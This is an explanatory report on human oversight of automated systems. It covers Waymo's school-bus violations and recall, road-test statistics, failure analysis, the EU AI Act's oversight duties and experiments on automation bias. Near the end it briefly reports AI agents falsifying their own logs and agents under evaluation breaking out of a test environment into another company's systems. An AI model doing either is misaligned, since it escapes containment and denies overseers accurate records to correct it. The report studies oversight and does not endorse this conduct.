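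The district took the five violations as proof that the repair did not work. But they had all happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its cars, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The later violations are better evidence. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four of them to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. The public counts don't quite agree. The district gave a total of 24 in mid-January, but Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, put it at 23 two weeks later. (One of the four dates, 13 December, was a Saturday, so it may be wrong.)

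A vehicle recall is a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars need not go back to a workshop. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo planned to file one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided to file on 2 December and submitted the report on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. Every car had received the new software three weeks earlier, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the cause on the public record.

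The report also shows that this fault explained only part of the problem. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven probably had another cause. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Even if the repair fully fixed this fault, cars could still have passed buses for other reasons.

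The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, published preliminary findings on the 12 January violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly, and the human check led it to commit the violation. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

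On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is surprising, because Austin recorded 19 violations before then and only six or seven since are publicly known. NHTSA is presumably counting incidents from other cities or from Waymo's own monitoring, but outsiders can't check because the totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

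Even if most incidents happened after the repair, the original fault did not necessarily return. NHTSA counts every time a vehicle passes a loading school bus, whatever the cause, and its count may cover a longer period after the repair than before it. Waymo, quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

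### One driver in three thousand cars

A driving test lasts perhaps half an hour. Examiners can rely on such a short sample of a person's driving because someone who copes well with ordinary traffic will usually know to stop for a school bus, and will still know it next month. Testing Waymo cars is far more efficient, since a test of one car covers every car with the same software. But the result may not hold after the next release, so a car that passed in July could have failed the same test in late September.

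Fines are also designed for cars that each have a separate driver. Austin put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and illegal passes by all drivers fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's assistant police chief told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo received 24 tickets, but these did not change the software in any of its cars, including those that had passed the buses.

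The comparison with repeat offenders is unfair to Waymo, though. Suppose a woman meets two stopped school buses a week and passes one in 500. She would commit a violation about once every five years, so she would be unlikely to get two tickets in one semester even if the first did not change her driving. A fleet that passed buses at the same rate but met 2,000 of them a week would commit four violations a week. To compare Waymo with people, we need to know how many stopped buses its cars met. NHTSA requested this number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but no answer is public. Waymo mentions "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* and claims to do better than human drivers around school buses, but nobody else can confirm this without the underlying figures.

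The fault affected Waymo's whole fleet, and Waymo updated every car in 12 days, whereas the district has to correct human drivers one ticket at a time. The tickets were probably more useful to Waymo as reports of a fault than as a punishment, since 24 tickets at $300 each come to $7,200.

### Strange errors and the crash record

Waymo told CBS News that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. The company's figures depend on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. If they are even roughly right, the cars are much safer overall than human drivers. The school-bus violations don't refute that, since none of those Waymo linked to the software fault led to a collision.

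The crash record also doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses, because a driver can be excellent in most situations and still be reliably bad in one. NHTSA had already investigated Waymo crashes with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and said that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid." If a person hit a gate in broad daylight, we would doubt her driving in general, because human skills tend to go together, but that inference is much weaker for software.

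In a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, a driverless car may have done better than a human driver would have. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo car struck her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and NHTSA is still investigating. One would expect a machine to be good at braking quickly, but waiting for a stopped school bus doesn't require quick reactions.

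People also pass stopped school buses. Of the six vehicles that passed the one in Austin on 12 January, five were ordinary passenger cars. The 2025 errors differed from human errors mainly in their cause. A human driver who passes a bus is usually impatient or not paying attention, while the software moved the car because it had taken account of the bus.

### How many miles a road test needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a company such as Waymo would have to drive its cars to show, by driving alone, that they were safe before releasing them. If fatal failures occur at a rate *F* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, the same expression as for an auditor's random checks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a tester must drive enough miles without a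 fatal failure to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*F* miles.

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so *n*, the number of test miles needed, is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This assumes nobody dies during the test; a death would increase the number of miles needed. Injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190) are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles.

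| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

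Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving can't establish safety in advance, and that developers and regulators also need other methods. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. At the human rates in the calculation, we would expect about 77 injuries over that distance, compared with about 15 for cars five times as safe. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a fair comparison could test the company's claim about injuries. But 100 million miles is too few to test a claim about deaths, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

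The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same throughout, but a new release can change it. Most of Waymo's 100 million miles provided no evidence of how the August software would behave next to a school bus.

But the school-bus fault was far more common than deaths. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to it came within about seven weeks and roughly 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would have received one about every three weeks if it drove where school buses have cameras. A road test could therefore have found this fault in a reasonable time, if someone had known to include school buses.

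### What engineers can list in advance

The standard way to decide what to test for is failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military adopted in the 1940s. A team goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part could fail, the effects and likely causes of each failure, and how someone would notice it. In the traditional version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures.

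Suppose that a team gives "drives on while a school bus has its stop arm out" a 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for detection, and multiplies the scores to get 80. It gives "brakes needlessly for a plastic bag" 3, 7 and 4, which multiply to 84, so needless braking ranks above a failure that endangers children. Because multiplying the scores can rank frequent nuisances above rare disasters, teams following the car industry's newer guidance consider severity first.

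Any competent team would have included passing a school bus in its list of possible failures, but it is much less likely to have listed the cause. The obvious causes are cameras missing the stop arm or software mistaking the bus for a truck. In the 2025 violations, the old feature was doing what its designers intended, keeping cars out of the way of buses, and it failed only once the new predictions gave it the wrong information. A part-by-part analysis can easily miss such a combination, and nobody can check every combination, since a program with 200 features has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

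The sociologist Charles Perrow made this the centre of *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve there stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was minor or understandable, but together they wrecked the reactor.

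Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, steps follow one another so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can intervene in time. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one that nobody anticipated. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact with the others in new ways.

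The school-bus case supports Perrow on complexity. The remote assistant also illustrates his point about safety devices, since Waymo added a person to resolve doubtful cases, which created a new way for a car to pass a bus. The case fits his second property, tight coupling, less well. A car behind a stopped bus can safely wait another minute, and Waymo could have stopped driving at school hours on the day it received the district's letter. Perrow's argument implies that lists will always be incomplete, but here an operator had weeks to respond to something missing from the list.

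### Lists, limits and reports

Longer lists would have helped more with the assistant's error than with the software fault. "The assistant gives the wrong answer" is an obvious entry with obvious precautions. Because a wrong "no" sends a car past children, while a wrong "yes" only delays it by a minute, Waymo could require a second person to confirm every "no", or keep the car still while its own sensors detect a stop arm.

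Simulation can find a fault whose cause nobody has listed, because a test needs to specify only the right result. Waymo could have run each new release through thousands of simulated bus stops and rejected any release in which a car moved before the bus's stop arm folded back. That might well have caught the August fault, if the simulated traffic had included the circumstances that triggered it. Physical tests are too small to find rare faults reliably. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. School Transportation News reports that another two or three violations followed. If the cars made 100 stops during the test, it had only an 18% chance of revealing a fault that affects one stop in 500.

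Under a staged release, a company gives new software to a few cars first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. The August software took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and Waymo knows of no event caused by the fault in that time. This isn't surprising, because 5% of the cars together drive about 100,000 miles a week, and with the software in only those cars we would expect one citation every 12 weeks. To catch the fault, the staged release would have had to last much longer, or Waymo would have had to review every encounter with a bus during the release instead of waiting for complaints.

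A company can also limit exposure by place or time. The district's proposed ban during school hours would have prevented the violation at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, and probably most of the others. The ban didn't depend on knowing the cause, so it would have worked equally well against the software fault, the assistant's wrong answer and whatever caused the remaining violations. But Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's crash figures are right, a few more people might have been hurt.

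Waymo has since accepted such limits for other hazards. In April 2026 an empty car detected water on a flooded stretch of road, slowed down, and drove into it. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted driving where floods were likely, four days before it decided on a recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix that April in which cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars around San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, so it restricted freeway driving again, this time for more than a month. As with the buses, the first remedy addressed one way the failure could happen but not another. But the limits kept the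 cars away from the danger while engineers looked for the cause.

Federal reporting rules were poorly suited to detecting driverless cars that pass stopped school buses. Companies must report certain crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that such a report led the agency to open an investigation within five days of the crash in Santa Monica. The rules don't cover passing a bus without hitting anyone, so NHTSA heard of the Atlanta incident from the media and took 25 days to open its investigation. If companies had been required to report every time their cars passed a stopped school bus, the agency might have known of the problem in September. Such reports could not have prevented the first violations, but they could have shortened the two months in which violations accumulated.

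The power to order a recall matters less when the company has already repaired every car, though Topka's question about a recall may have prompted Waymo to file one. Federal investigations also move more slowly than software changes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time Waymo will have replaced the software several times. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the repair almost a year after Waymo finished it.

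NHTSA could speed this up by requiring companies to report, for each software version, how many stopped school buses their cars met and how many they passed. If cars running the old version passed one bus in 500 and cars running the repaired version passed none of their first 1,500, NHTSA could be 95% confident that the repair had lowered the rate. With thousands of encounters a week, the cars would meet 1,500 stopped buses within days.

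## Human oversight as a legal duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union is making a human overseer compulsory for many automated systems through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sets duties for the companies that develop "high-risk" systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). High-risk systems include many used for biometrics, hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products.

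### What an overseer must be able to do

Under the Act's rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in its amended form, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
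- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or overrule its output, in any particular situation;
- halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for deployers. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Someone contesting a decision would need both the notice and the logs, but the six-month minimum is short if a fault takes years to come to light, as Horizon's did.

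Article 14 describes conditions for good oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, or require anyone to measure it. A provider could give an overseer a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer could still approve every wrong output. A regulator might object that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, but would need evidence of how overseers perform.

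The duty to remain aware of automation bias is especially weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The duty also covers only excessive trust, but the arbitrators in breast screening often trusted the machine too little.

Overseers also need information that their employer may not have. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a checklist for hiring systems built on another company's language model. They warn that the hiring system's builder may not get enough technical information from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. In the process they describe, software extracts information from each CV, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. If the software misreads an unusual page layout and scores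 a good applicant too low for the shortlist, a recruiter who sees only the shortlist won't see that applicant and can't correct the error.

### Two people and one match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers added that both people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator.

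The requirement for two reviewers does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A stadium may therefore need two reviewers to turn away a banned supporter even when the police do not need two to arrest him, although a mistaken arrest does more harm.

Two people can work separately and still make the same mistake, because both review matches selected by the same software. A false match usually shows two people who resemble each other, so reviewers get the hardest cases. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system for detecting fraudulent passport applications. The software searched a large database for faces like the applicant's, and people then looked for the applicant in the results. They made errors more than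 half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

In a hypothetical set of 100 false matches, 80 pair faces that are not very alike, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of these. The other 20 pair near-doubles, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 80% of these. One reviewer would therefore confirm 20 of the 100. Two reviewers would both confirm about 13, nearly all of them near-doubles, even if they worked in different rooms and never spoke. If their errors were independent across all the cases, they would both confirm only 4. Eckhardt and Lee made the same argument about separately written programs.

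Their errors will overlap even more if the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already confirmed the machine's match. An organisation could reduce this by hiding the first reviewer's answer and the machine's confidence score. It could also mix in pairs of photographs known to show different people, so reviewers can't assume nearly every pair is a match. Better still, one reviewer could check something other than the face. A ticket or work record showing that the suspect was in another city would expose a false match, however alike the two faces were.

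The rule requires both reviewers to agree before anyone acts, so adding a second reviewer protects innocent people but also causes more true matches to be missed. If each reviewer recognises 90% of true matches and their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 81%. In breast screening, by contrast, a second reader raises the number of cancers flagged, because either reader can put a woman forward for recall.

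### Redundancy and the new dates

*Article 15* of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backups and fail-safe plans. It does not require the redundant parts to fail independently. A second copy of a hiring model on another server would protect an employer against a power cut, but it would reject the same good applicants. A fail-safe plan, such as sending unreadable CVs to a person, could help with errors that both copies make, provided the system detects when it has failed to read one.

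Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An overseer learns little from a single figure, because a system that is 97% accurate may make most of its errors on one type of case. With a breakdown by type, she would know which cases to check most closely.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, postponed both dates, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by the end of that month. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics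 and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. So nobody has yet seen how the oversight rule works as a binding duty, and arguments for and against it rely on evidence from elsewhere.

### Green's objection

Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they relied on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

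Green objects to each approach. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends. Discretion to override the machine helps only if officials know when to use it, and the evidence suggests that they often don't. In Green and Yiling Chen's experiments, people who saw a program's estimate of a defendant's risk still made less accurate predictions than the program did alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the program's. In a study of Kentucky judges, the judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. The usual ways of making oversight meaningful, such as explaining the machine's reasoning, have not reliably helped people spot its errors, and explanations sometimes lead people to trust it more.

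An overseer can do harm by trusting a machine too much or by overruling it when it is right. If a program gets 20 of 200 cases wrong, and an official corrects 14 of these but also overturns 9 right answers, the number of errors falls to 15. If the official corrects only 5 and overturns the same 9, it rises to 24. In an annual report, the 14 reversals in the second case may look like active supervision, even though they increased the number of errors.

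Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges not to give it too much weight. If judges can't do this, the safeguard that justified using the score doesn't exist. Requiring human oversight also lets the vendor and the agency blame the person who formally made the decision when something goes wrong.

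Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and that evidence supports the human oversight it proposes. If there is no such evidence, the agency would have to run tests. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. Under most current policies, an agency adopts a system assuming that oversight will work, and critics have to show afterwards that it doesn't.

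One objection is that this holds machines to a standard that human decision-makers seldom meet. An agency that rejects an imperfect algorithm will keep using officials who may be slower and just as biased, so the tests should compare the proposed system with current practice. Public review also takes time, and a council with hundreds of small programs could not debate each one.

Some overseers do better than Green's argument suggests. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-protection hotline who used a program that scored each report for risk. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from them. The staff also had other information about each case, such as what the caller had said.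 A reviewer who sees only the machine's output and its explanation has much less information. This supports Green's demand for tests, because whether oversight works seems to depend on details that differ between offices.

### Overseers put to the test

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a test of whether overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

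Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those advised by the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule the system.

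Discrimination is difficult to notice in a single decision. If a man and a woman are about equally qualified, a recommendation to hire the man looks reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations, which a computer can do more easily than a recruiter handling individual cases. An employer that relied on recruiters to overrule the system "in any particular situation" could therefore miss discrimination even if every recruiter were attentive.

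*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger effect of biased advice. In the experiment, 528 people chose between job applicants of different races with CVs of similar quality. Without AI, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose all groups at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even those who thought the advice poor or unimportant sometimes followed it. The AI was simulated and the participants were not filling real jobs. Recruiters with more at stake might resist biased advice more, although the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not.

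Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the usual stereotypes. But such a test addresses only a bias that the organisation already suspects. A test about race would not prepare a recruiter for a program that marks down people who studied abroad.

The effort of disagreeing with a machine also affects how often people do it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling images. Some participants had to correct the errors they flagged, while others only had to flag them. Those who had to correct errors engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who liked it.

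Many organisations unintentionally create the same incentive. Busy officials will tend to accept a recommendation if accepting it takes one click but rejecting it requires a written paragraph. The employer could require a short reason for either decision, or have officials record their own view before they see the recommendation. It might also choose sceptical overseers, but would need to check how often they reject correct advice.

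None of these experiments followed overseers through months of routine work, when errors are rarer and attention probably declines. An employer can test for this decline by planting known errors among real cases. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends measures that include the share of planted errors caught, the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer formally approves decisions but lacks the practical capacity to judge them. It also notes that a high approval rate can mean either a good system or a careless review. Planted errors help to tell these apart, and the employer can remove them before they affect anyone.

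### Are existing institutions enough?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is more optimistic. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions should therefore have time to adapt, as they did to electricity and computers. Engineers already have ways to control systems without one person reading every output, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a program can access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a larger part of many people's jobs. Companies have a commercial reason to do this well, because badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of adaptation. American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because of automated trading,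 and regulators responded with new curbs such as automatic pauses in trading.

The comparison with earlier technology has limits when a machine takes over an employee's work. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, are more likely to fail together, and may produce more than people can realistically review.

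Narayanan and Kapoor's tools can deal with some of this. An automatic pause acts as fast as the trading it stops, and a limit on what a program can access contains the damage even if every copy fails. But a pause has to be triggered by a signal, such as a sudden fall in prices. The biased advice in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would not trigger one, and an employer that lost good applicants this way might never find out. Existing institutions will probably adapt well to errors that are damaging and obvious. They have less reason to adapt to errors that go unnoticed, especially when someone outside the organisation suffers the consequences.

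Rosenbacke and colleagues also look to existing institutions, but want companies to adopt particular old rules now. Above all, they want a named person with something to lose to answer for each important decision, as a surgeon, pilot or auditor does when signing. An organisation that claims to be in control should have to give that person's name, the date the arrangement began and a number that outsiders can check. It should also have to give an example of somebody using or testing the power to stop the system, or admit that nobody has. This is stricter than a duty to provide a stop button. They also want protection for anyone who objects, as on a Toyota assembly line, where any worker can halt production without fear of punishment.

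The rule would also cover AI agents, because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. A separate system would record what the agent did, because some agents have falsified their own logs.

The remedy is easy to reuse, but it works only if the named person can detect the problem. Lawyers who signed briefs with invented citations risked their reputations, and subpostmasters who signed Horizon's accounts risked prison, but neither group could tell from those risks which cases or figures were false. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a person cannot stop a problem she cannot see, and that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. They cite the surgeon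 who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge the person by whether she dealt properly with the available evidence and warnings, rather than by the outcome.

Detection can also take longer than the work it is meant to control. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and reached another company's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They propose that AI companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Companies would also state in advance which checks they must finish before the next step, so that unanswered questions about one system do not pile up while they train another. A long check is not necessarily a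 good one, but a widening gap between building and checking times would at least show that checking was falling behind.

The paper describes the old mechanisms as "principles, not proof". Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the remedy. The paper's own examples include failures. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

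Kasneci and Kasneci want safety reviews to cover the institution as well as the system. Before counting faster work as progress, reviewers would ask whether the system improves or weakens the organisation's ability to correct errors. They would check whether people can trace a decision to its evidence, contest it, have an expert overrule it and learn from near misses. This could reveal harm that doesn't show up in an accuracy test. If an insurer replaces its junior claims staff with a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, its results will improve at first. Ten years later, it may have few senior staff who learned to assess claims themselves and can tell when the model is wrong.

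The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. Some of its suggested measures would also be hard to apply. To calculate what share of wrong outputs people correct in time, for instance, an organisation would need to recheck a random sample to estimate how many it missed. Even a rough answer could be useful before a purchase, however, and it can also count in a machine's favour. A program that looks up every citation in a brief, or searches millions of branch accounts for a duplicated delivery, helps people find errors they would otherwise have missed.
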